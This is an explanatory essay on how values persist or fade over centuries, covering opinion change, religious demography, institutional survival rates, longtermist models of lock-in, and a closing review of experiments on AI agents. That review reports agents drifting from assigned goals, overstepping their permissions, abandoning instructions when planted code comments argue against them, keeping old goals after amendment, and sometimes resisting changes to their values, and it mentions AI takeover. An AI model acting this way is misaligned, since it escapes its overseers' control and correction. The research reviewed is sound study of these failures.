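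Souza (2020) found a similar pattern in Brazilian polls, using arguments about liberty as well as harm and fairness. Jansson and Strimling (2025) found some experimental support in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, where they gave 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. Arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while the other kinds mostly persuaded conservatives. But the experiment was small, and the panel studies suggest that most changes in people's answers don't last. The theory fits those studies best if arguments mostly affect young people, or if they convert a small number of adults every year for decades.

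Opinion seems to follow arguments that appeal to nearly everyone, but this doesn't establish moral progress, because an argument can persuade people without being right. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* more cautiously describes an imbalance in what persuades people. If everyone responded to arguments about purity and only half the population responded to arguments about fairness, the same model would predict a steady move towards purity. A conservative can also fairly object that nobody has refuted his arguments, and that they lose support only because many people don't care about what he cares about. Hout's trends don't establish progress either, because he classifies an answer as liberal if people who call themselves liberals tend to give it.

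The studies are therefore evidence of progress by standards that these societies already widely share. If people came to accept gay marriage by applying an old concern for fairness to a case they had ignored, their opinions changed a great deal, but their deeper values may hardly have changed. Earlier generations who shared that concern might have approved on reflection, in which case the change would not be value drift. But for someone who valued sexual purity for its own sake, the change would be a loss that better information wouldn't make up for.

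The process also depends on politics, since a government that censored debate could stop it. Strimling says in Nautilus' *The Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism* that it can't work unless people discuss the issues, and Souza limits the theory to countries with liberals and free speech. Winning an argument may also change what people say more than what they do. For example, many Americans told pollsters they would ban factory farming but kept buying its products.

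### Whether believers will outnumber everyone else

Opinion could also change direction because some groups have more children than others. In *The Future of World Religions* (2015), the Pew Research Center estimated that Muslim women had an average of 3.1 children, Christian women 2.7 and women with no religion 1.7. Mainly for this reason, it projected that the share of the world's population without a religion would fall from 16% in 2010 to 13% in 2050, even though it expected 61 million more people to leave religions than to join them.

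Larger families may not increase the religious share of a population if many children leave their parents' faith. Suppose half of a country's women are religious and have 2.7 children each, while the other half are secular and have 1.7. Religious parents will then raise 61% of the next generation. If more than about 19% of their children leave and no secular children convert, religious people will be a minority of that generation.

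If these rates stayed constant and a fraction *r* of religious children kept the faith, the religious share of the population would eventually settle at

2.7*r* − 1.7.

The religious share of the population would settle at 73% if one child in ten left religion and at 19% if three in ten did. Religion would disappear only if more than 37% left in every generation, and secular people would disappear only if nobody left. Having more children therefore doesn't guarantee that a group will take over, because some of those children join its rivals.

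Differences in birth rates have sometimes decided which values spread. *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (Hout, Greeley and Wilde, 2001) examined why conservative Protestant churches had grown relative to more liberal ones among Americans born between 1903 and 1973. It attributed about three-quarters of the shift to conservative women having more children and having them earlier. Since then, people leaving their religion has become a more important factor. In 2022 Pew projected that Christians would fall from 64% of Americans in 2020 to between 35% and 54% in 2070, depending mostly on how many people left Christianity.

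People leaving religion have recently raised the nonreligious share of the world's population as well. In *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), Pew found that the share of people with no religion rose from 23.3% to 24.2%, although it had earlier projected a decline. (The starting figure is higher than in the 2015 report mainly because Pew revised its estimates for China.) About three people left Christianity for each one who joined. Ten years is too short to show that the projection for 2050 is wrong, but the unexpected rise shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about how many people will leave or join a religion.

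Small, strict groups may be better at keeping their members. The Amish, Protestants who avoid much modern technology, have large families, and about 85% of their children join the church as adults. Their population in North America has doubled about every 20 years, from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today. At that rate, there would be more than 400 million Amish in two centuries. But they would run out of cheap farmland and of non-Amish neighbours to buy their produce long before then, and nobody knows how many of their children would stay under those conditions.

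## How long institutions last and how fast influence fades

Communities, churches and governments can end before their trends are complete. Historians and political scientists have estimated how often this happens to constitutions, empires and rulers. Philosophers use similar mathematics to ask how long the effects of a deliberate action are likely to last.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of a group still exists after a given number of years. If the hazard rate, or yearly chance of ending, stays constant at *h*, the share surviving *t* years is about

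e^(−*ht*).

Hazard rates often change with age. An adult's risk of dying rises every decade, whereas a restaurant that has survived five years is usually less likely to close than one that opened last month. A group's average risk can also fall while each member's risk stays the same. Suppose half of a country's charities each have a 2% chance of closing every year and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average risk starts at about 1%. After 500 years nearly all the fragile charities have closed, so the average risk among the survivors is about 0.1%, although no charity has become safer. An institution's great age is therefore evidence that it was sturdy to begin with, but not that it grew sturdier as it aged.

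### Constitutions

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) uses historical data from many countries to study why some constitutions outlast others. According to a University of Illinois summary of the book, only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, which implies an average hazard rate of about 3.6% a year. The publisher's description gives a figure of nine years, which would imply about 7.4%. On either figure, Adams greatly overestimated how long a typical constitution lasts.

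In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because by then most of the adults alive when it began would be dead, and the dead had no right to bind the living.

Constitutions don't all face the same risk of ending. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) treats ambitious leaders as the main threat, and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. Age seems to matter too. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions Like Marriage* reports that the risk changes as a constitution ages in a similar way to the risk of divorce as a marriage ages, in at least some cultures.

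By 2014, only 14 of the 900 or so national constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). This figure understates how long constitutions last, since many of the 900 had been enacted less than a century earlier. Norway's, which dates from 1814, is one of the 14. Ginsburg and Melton think it lasted mainly because it is easy to change.

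If they are right, a constitution may survive by giving up some of its founders' aims. Norway's constitution originally barred Jews from the kingdom, but parliament repealed the ban in 1851. Adams drafted most of the Massachusetts constitution of 1780, which is still in force. It still separates the executive from the legislature, as he wanted, but it stopped requiring towns to pay for Protestant teachers of religion in 1833. A constitution's age therefore doesn't show how long its original values have lasted, which can only be learned by reading the amendments.

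### Empires and ageing states

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted a constant hazard rate, meaning that an old empire was no more likely to collapse in a given year than a young one. The average implies a risk of about 0.45% a year, which gives an empire about a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1 in 840,000 chance of lasting 3,000.

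Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied hundreds of premodern states and found instead that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states may become more fragile as they damage their environment, grow more unequal or let elites extract more from everyone else.

The second result deserves more weight because it comes from a much larger sample, and 41 empires are too few to rule out a moderate rise in risk. Both results also depend on the choice of dates. The Roman Empire's lifespan is almost 1,000 years shorter if it ended in 476 rather than in 1453, when Constantinople fell. Neither study covers modern states, which have better medicine and communications but also nuclear weapons.

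A state's values can outlast it. The Han dynasty fell in AD 220, but officials were still studying Confucian classics 1,600 years later. These hazard rates may therefore overstate how quickly values disappear. They may also understate it, since a state can change its values completely without falling.

### Dictators who don't age

Sandberg's estimate that dictators would rule for only about four more years if they did not age comes from a simple statistical exercise. In the podcast interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he described fitting a Cox proportional hazards model to a database of political leaders and then removing the effect of age. The model estimates how much a characteristic like age multiplies the rate at which leaders leave power. The average authoritarian ruler lasted about 12 years, so four more years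 would be an increase of a third.

Stopping aging would extend dictators' rule only slightly, because most lose power for other reasons. According to Sandberg, a new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his rivals, stays low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because he is getting old. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and the people most likely to remove one are the powerful men around him. Caplan disagrees about at least one case, giving an ageless Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia.

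An average gain of four years could also come from a few very long reigns. If one dictator in 250 ruled for an extra 1,000 years and the other 249 gained nothing, the average gain would be four years. We can't tell from Sandberg's data whether such a dictator exists, because every ruler in it was mortal.

Ageing may also matter more now than it did for most of recorded history. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He considers better medicine and better methods of holding on to power as possible explanations.

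When a dictator dies in office, his regime usually survives. *When Dictators Die* argues that, unlike most changes of leader, a death in office creates little opportunity for a change of regime. But the surviving regime can still change course. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao died in 1976, and within a few years it was dismantling his collective farms. If Mao had lived forever, a great deal of Maoism might have survived, even though the party itself might have lasted no longer.

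### When an organisation outlives its purpose

Some of the longest-lasting institutions are religious. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2010) examined all the Benedictine abbeys that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They lasted almost 500 years on average, more than twice as long as Arbesman's empires. Because the study included the abbeys that failed, it avoids the bias of looking only at famous survivors.

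The abbeys didn't fail independently of one another, though. Around 1803 the Bavarian government closed nearly all the monasteries in its territory. In England, a single act of Parliament in 1547 abolished more than 2,000 chantries, which were endowments that paid priests to pray for the founder's soul, often for ever. A founder who had endowed ten chantries would have lost them all. Parliament abolished them partly because Protestants no longer believed the prayers did any good and partly because the Crown wanted the money.

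Some founders' purposes do survive. The Hospital of St Cross in Winchester, which a bishop founded in the 1130s, still houses elderly men and gives bread and beer to travellers who ask. It nearly lost its purpose in the nineteenth century, when its master kept much of the income for himself.

All Souls College, Oxford, has survived since 1438, but its founders wanted the fellows to pray for the souls of Englishmen who had died fighting in France. It survived the abolition of the chantries because it was also a place of study, and study is now its purpose. The al-Azhar mosque in Cairo changed even more. Shia rulers founded it around 970 and used it to teach their doctrine. After Saladin overthrew them, it passed to the Sunnis, and it is now one of the most important centres of Sunni learning.

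Purposes can fade even when nobody opposes them. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young married craftsmen who had completed an apprenticeship. Both funds ran for the 200 years he wanted, and Boston's grew to about $5 million. But apprenticeships became rare in the nineteenth century, so few people qualified for the loans, and the managers put much of the money into other investments.

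An organisation therefore has to both stay open and keep its purpose to carry out its founder's wishes. Suppose it has a 0.2% chance of closing each year, about the rate observed for the abbeys, and a separate 0.2% chance each year of abandoning its purpose. It then has a 14% chance of still existing after 1,000 years, but less than a 2% chance of still existing and doing what its founder wanted. The rate for abandoning a purpose is invented, since nobody seems to have measured it for a representative group of institutions.

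### A survival curve for influence

Anyone can make a difference that lasts a billion years. Shining a laser pointer at the sky does so by adding photons to distant space, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019). Making a lasting difference to anything that matters is much harder. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future, and Tarsney examines the objection that those effects fade over time.

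In a later version of the paper, Tarsney separates two reasons why this might happen. People might lack the power to change the far future, or they might have the power but not know how to use it. He finds ignorance more plausible. Someone who knew the true odds of every possible action could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. Real forecasters know far less than that. In the best-known study, the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance within about five years, and Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

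His model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life soon, which he counts as one unit of value. The alternative is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Its benefits begin 1,000 years from now, and their expected value if humanity stays on Earth is

EV = *p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t*, for *t* from 0 to *T*.

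(These symbols slightly simplify Tarsney's own.)

- *p* is how much the action raises the chance that the world is in the better state at the start of the far future.
- *v* is how much more value there is each year in the better state than in the worse one.
- *r* is the expected number of outside events per year that would cancel the difference.
- *t* is the number of years since the start of the far future, and *T* is when Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 500 million years.

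The term e^(−*rt*), the survival curve for influence, gives the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the action's effect. An effect can end in two ways. If the action saved civilisation, a later catastrophe might destroy it anyway. If the action failed and humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from space. The effect of changing a society's values can end in similar ways. A coup might overturn a good constitution, or a later movement might have won the same rights without the original reformers.

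Tarsney chooses deliberately pessimistic numbers. He supposes that if all of humanity worked for 1,000 years on surviving, it could raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets *v* at 600,000 units a year, the equivalent of six billion healthy people. Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ units a year. When *r* isn't too small, the integral is roughly 1/*r*, so the total is about

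(1.2 × 10⁻⁸)/*r*.

The long-term option therefore beats public health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, which means fewer than one cancelling event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding.

The threshold is much easier to meet if humanity settles space. The value produced each year is then *v* plus an extra amount for each settled star, and the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time because settlers spread in every direction. Tarsney assumes that they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. Under these assumptions, the long-term option has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. Over much of the range of *r*, cutting it to a tenth multiplies the expected value by 10,000, because events are less likely to cancel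 the effect before most of the stars are settled.

Both thresholds depend heavily on *p* and *v*. If a million dollars could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and Earth one day supported 100 times as much value as it does now, the threshold for a civilisation that never left Earth would rise from 0.0000012% to about 0.6% a year. This is slightly higher than the rate at which Arbesman's empires fell, so someone who used the historical rate as a guess for *r* could reach either conclusion, depending on *p* and *v*.

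The thresholds also apply to preventing a catastrophe. Tarsney expects *r* to be higher for attempts to change values or institutions, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. Applying the model to values would require new estimates of *p*, *v* and *r*, and *r* would be the hardest to estimate.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Nobody knows the value of *r*, so Tarsney also averages over the possibilities. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that *r* is as low as one in a million per year. If both happen, the long-term option is worth about 47 million units. The chance of both is one in a million, so this case contributes about 47 units to the average, far more than the single unit from public health. The other possibilities barely affect the result.

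He then allows a small chance of faster travel, and a one in a million chance, given space settlement, that each star supports vast numbers of happy digital minds. These raise the expected value to at least 160 billion units. Nearly all of it comes from the combination of space settlement, a low *r* and digital minds, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹². That probability is separate from *p*, the tiny chance that the money makes any difference.

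Tarsney thinks this should make people uneasy. If a large enough payoff can always outweigh a tiny probability, a stranger could talk you out of your savings by promising a big enough reward. Philosophers call such reasoning "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. Many suspect something is wrong with it but haven't agreed on a replacement.

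One test of how much a choice depends on unlikely outcomes is to ignore the best and worst outcomes, up to some small combined probability, and see whether the decision changes. On pessimistic assumptions, Tarsney thinks that ignoring a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to favour public health. On more optimistic assumptions, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. The inputs are partly subjective. An anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of the most extravagant scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

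He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if people are willing to maximise expected value, but may depend on these tiny probabilities. He also sees some reason to care more about the next few thousand or million years than the next few billion. If *r* is one in 100,000 a year, for example, 99% of the expected value comes within roughly the first million years.

### The race between drift and lock-in

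Tarsney's model keeps *r* constant, so every effect eventually fades. A lock-in of values would change this by reducing *r* almost to zero. The lasting influence of a set of values would then depend on whether it survived until the lock-in.

Let δ be the yearly chance that a set of values drifts away, and λ the yearly chance that someone locks it in. If both are small and constant, the chance that neither has happened by year *t* is e^(−(λ+δ)*t*). Multiplying this by λ and adding up over all future years gives the chance that lock-in comes first, a ratio of the same form as the one for Tomasik's alien values:

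λ/(λ + δ).

Suppose δ is 0.5%, close to the rate at which ancient empires collapsed. Lock-in then comes first about 67% of the time if λ is 1%, but only about 2% of the time if λ is 0.01%.

The formula also shows how lock-in would change the survival curve. With δ at 0.5%, the chance that the original values are still in place is as follows:

| Years from now | No lock-in possible | λ = 0.01% | λ = 1% |
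|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 61% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 67% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 2.0% | 67% |

For the first century, a world with a small chance of lock-in looks almost identical to a world with none. After 10,000 years, the original values have a one in 50 chance of surviving in the first world and essentially no chance in the second. Five thousand years of history is too short a record to tell which world we live in, or whether conquest will ever end.

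Uncertainty about λ also lowers the chance that lock-in comes first. If λ seems equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, that chance is about 34%, the average of the results for the two values. Using the average λ in the formula would give 50%, which is too high.

Lock-in may be impossible until certain technologies exist. If they are *d* years away, the original values must first survive the wait, so the formula becomes

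e^(−δ*d*) × λ/(λ + δ).

If δ is 0.5%, and λ is 1% once the technologies arrive, a 50-year wait for them reduces the chance from 67% to 52%, and a 500-year wait reduces it to about 5%.

All these results assume that drift and lock-in are independent. They may not be, since advanced AI might make it possible to fix values and also put different people, or machines, in charge of choosing them. The formula also treats drift as all or nothing, although a society can keep its belief in democracy while changing its religious beliefs. The model helps show which assumptions matter, but δ and λ are guesses, because an empire's hazard rate is only a rough substitute for δ and there is no history of permanent lock-ins from which to estimate λ.

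### Whether this century is different

Hanson thinks people tend to overestimate their long-run influence. In *Future Influence Is Hard*, he imagines someone 1,000 years ago who knew that an industrial revolution was likely within the next few millennia. This person might have helped their family or perhaps their nation, but would have found it very hard to change the course of civilisation. The same was true at most other times. Hanson doubts that individuals have always had great influence, so he argues that anyone who claims to have it now must explain what has changed.

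Hanson also suspects a bias. Activists tell voters far more than once a generation that the coming election is the most important in a generation. People who discuss the far future mostly describe outcomes they would like and pay much less attention to how anyone could bring them about, which suggests to him that they are partly showing off their values. He still thinks influence is possible, and he advises working out which futures are most likely and trying to bring about small variations on them.

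MacAskill accepts that he has to say what has changed, and he points to AI. His 2025 essay for Forethought cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He expects the country or alliance that leads in AI to become far more powerful than the others, and thinks its leaders will want to protect their position. He adds that a small spacecraft could carry an AGI and the tools to build an industrial base, and that sending one to every star system in the Milky Way would use only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems are easy to defend, early settlers could keep the ones they claimed.

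These considerations are behind his estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and each is equally likely today. The variance would fall by a third if events this century changed the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%. Another way to get the same fall is a one in three chance that the outcome is completely settled by 2100 and a two in three chance that it remains as open as it is now. The estimate fits both cases, but it doesn't measure how much control people will have, because it includes futures settled by accident or by machines that nobody meant to empower.

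MacAskill doesn't give a calculation for it either. The Metaculus forecasts are about when AGI will arrive, and the step from AGI to a permanent effect on values rests on his judgment about what powerful people will be able and willing to do. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century, the chance that it arrives and causes lock-in is 30% for someone who thinks one AGI transition in three would cause lock-in, and 3% for someone who thinks one in 30 would.

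Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) similarly judges that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It also argues that people who think only extinction has lasting effects should worry less about an AI takeover than many of them do. Machines that killed everyone would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who calls this a lasting loss has to believe that the machines' values would make a predictable difference for a very long time, and it would then be odd to deny that human values could do the same.

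Even extinction may not have permanent effects. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. He also gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth does. In Tarsney's terms, either event would cancel the difference between humanity surviving and dying out.

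The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed a related objection against people who think the risk of extinction is high. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he considers a simple model in which each century is worth *v* and humanity has the same chance *ρ* of dying out in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*.

If a century has value *v*, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* × *v*. Even removing the risk completely for 100 years therefore adds only the value of one century, because the danger returns afterwards. The benefit is astronomical only if the risk falls soon and stays very low, and Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons for expecting this are good enough. Tarsney also finds such a lasting fall speculative, and points out that settling other planets would offer little protection against engineered diseases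 or hostile AI.

The same arithmetic applies to values. If a set of values has a 20% chance of being lost each century, protecting it perfectly until 2126 adds only one century to its expected life. To extend it much further, its defenders would have to lower the risk in later centuries too, as MacAskill imagines a regime doing when it reaches lock-in escape velocity.

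## Experiments on whether AI systems keep their values

Machines can carry someone's values into the far future only if they keep those values. Finnveden and colleagues think AI staff could be more loyal than human staff, while Tomasik suspects that values would drift faster in machines. Researchers can now test small parts of this dispute on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Many of the tests use "agents", language models that can take actions, such as buying shares or editing files, over many steps without a person's help.

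### Holding to a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage investments at a fictional firm. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. During 30 simulated quarters, each agent then received emails from worried pension funds, news of more profitable competitors and other messages that favoured profit, but none ordered it to change its goal. In other runs, the goal was profit and the messages favoured environmental aims.

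The researchers compared each run with one in which the agent faced no pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal, the drift score is

φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure),

or zero if the pressure didn't reduce φ. An agent that invested 80% of its money in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and completely ignore the other one removed most of the drift.

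Agents had more difficulty in another test, which required them to pursue profit temporarily, notice when they had made enough, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, some with 64 such quarters, although it sometimes failed to sell a few unsuitable stocks it already held.

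The agents may have drifted partly by imitating their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. Drift was greater when they filled the record with examples of the agent replying in gibberish. They consider the evidence for imitation only suggestive, because most of the correlations they checked weren't statistically significant.

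Newer models resist the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. But when the newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, along with a record of its drift, several continued the drift. In the version with a temporary goal, most put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in every version of the trading test.

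Resetting AI workers may not stop experience from changing their values. A fresh copy usually needs some record of what has happened so far, and that record can pass on the drift.

Letting copies vote may not help much either. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions, running each task four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs. If three copies each independently had an 85% chance of overstepping, a majority would do so about 94% of the time, making the vote less reliable than a single copy.

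Some agents kept their old goal when they should have changed it. Menon and colleagues let agents seek profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while a version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched. Founders who wanted their machines to obey a properly amended constitution would consider this persistence a failure.

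### When instructions conflict with training

An agent that abandons its instructions may be keeping values it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks with rules that put one value ahead of another. Under one rule, the agent had to skip a security check so that a payment service would run faster. The code contained comments with arguments for breaking the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning from regulators.

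GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. It drifted much less when the rule put security first. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to abandon a rule that told them to export personal data without anonymising it once comments urged them to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes broke a rule protecting privacy when comments argued that the full data would be more useful.

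For GPT-5 mini and Haiku, the instructions were less durable than the leanings that probably came from training. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build lasting values into a machine, but it also means that an attacker who can write comments in the code could turn an agent against legitimate orders by inventing a security scare. Arike and colleagues had noticed something similar in the trading test, where appeals to helpfulness or to avoiding harm caused more drift than blunt demands.

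### Changes that aren't changes of goal

Agents can change their manner while still working towards the same goal. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions in which people had used agents for real work, mostly programming. They copied the state of a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy. A model that would normally deny having preferences might now name Python as its favourite programming language.

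In a test of one long session on 23 models, 17 became noticeably less like the reserved assistants their developers had trained. The change often appeared early and didn't keep growing. Records from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change didn't depend on what a particular user had said. One short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models that received it.

Agents also stop before finishing their tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of items from software repositories. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but in each condition they completed only three of the nine that required 100. An agent that stops at 80 may have lost count or submitted duplicates, so stopping early doesn't necessarily mean it has abandoned the goal of reaching 100.

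Storing a founder's values in a purpose-built AI, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, also requires the AI to copy those values accurately. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had three language models play 1,200 people whose values came from real answers to the World Values Survey. The characters held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as unions and the retirement age. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, while only 2–7% drifted later. However, each character consisted mainly of some personal details and a rough rating on two scales of values, and a founder could supply far more information.

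### What training does to values

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training follows, usually in two stages. The model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns to favour the better of two answers (preference optimisation).

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models answered 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion as post-training went on. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

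Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, one Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration. It was already about as neutral as it would get within the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral. Each shift matched the leaning of the answers in the dataset, although the makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

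Preference optimisation on two popular datasets usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems too strong, since one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely. The better and worse answers in these datasets differed mostly in style, so they gave little information about which position to take. The researchers then made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another method barely changed support, because it penalises a model for moving far from its earlier answers.

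These results fit Tomasik's suspicion that machines' values are easy to change, at least for someone who controls the training. They are not evidence that values change by accident, because a finished model's internal settings stay the same until someone retrains it.

Giving a model only one chosen value is difficult. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that after training on about 3,500 examples of justice, models expressed that value in roughly half of their answers or more. After training on over 150,000 examples of curiosity, they expressed curiosity in less than a quarter. Training a model to express one value also made it express others.

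*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will become harder to retrain as they become more capable. It proposes testing this by measuring how much training it takes to reverse a model's refusals, but the prediction is still a conjecture. Arike and colleagues mention that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when nobody has told them to. This could entrench mistaken values as easily as good ones.

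### A feedback loop between people and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a whole population could become trapped in its existing beliefs because models learn from people and people learn from models. Users take a chatbot for an independent source, although it learned its opinions partly from them. They hear their own views repeated, count them as new evidence and become more confident. The next version of the chatbot then learns from people who are surer of those views. Qiu, He and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas has become dominant and persistent, which is a looser definition than Finnveden and colleagues use.

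In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, so anyone who relied on these alone would eventually get the right answer. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting an opinion as much as one's own. Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, the loop multiplies it by

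(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows until it outweighs the new measurements, and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights of 0.05 give a product of 0.25, so the loop does no lasting harm, but weights of 0.2 give a product of 4, which leads the group to a wrong answer.

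Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so even millions of users may not push the product above 1. The people in the model never talk to one another or realise that the AI has learned from them. They are estimating a number that has a correct value, but there may be no correct answer about what ultimately matters.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played a trusted authority that summarized the group's views for its members. One of the four topics was whether a falling population would be good for young people. After many rounds, the characters' opinions on every topic had gathered near one extreme. But the characters received no new evidence, and their instructions told them how far to trust the authority.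 They may also have agreed more readily than real people would, since one model played them all.

The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations over a year. They arranged the ideas in users' messages in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two random ideas were in it. During the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the less capable GPT-3.5.

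The researchers also examined the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human writing. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards after all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six tests pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the test using the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

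Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence because something else might have changed around the same dates. The measure also tracks the ideas people raise with a chatbot, not their beliefs about them. If thousands of students started asking for help with the same essay on religion, measured diversity would fall even if none of them changed their minds.

### Whether AI makes people think alike

Even if no single belief is locked in, AI could narrow the range of opinions people hold and so weaken their influence over culture, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Most of the evidence so far concerns writing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group more alike, and another in which people who brainstormed with a language model had less varied ideas.

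Similar prose needn't mean similar values, since two people can use the same chatbot to write equally polished letters for and against abortion. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a more worrying finding, which suggests that AI help can steer writers towards the viewpoints a model tends to express. It matters whether the writers still hold those views months later, and in the American panel surveys, most changes in adults' answers didn't last.

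Research on systems that recommend videos and posts, an older technology, is also a reason for caution. Some randomised trials found that these systems trap people in echo chambers, but other studies found the opposite, and Qiu and colleagues report that reviews of this research haven't reached a firm conclusion. Language models can also suggest ideas that a person wouldn't have thought of, so their effect may depend on how people use them. The World Values Survey's 2024–2026 wave covers a period when chatbots were already popular, but it will be hard to separate their influence from that of everything else that changed in those years.

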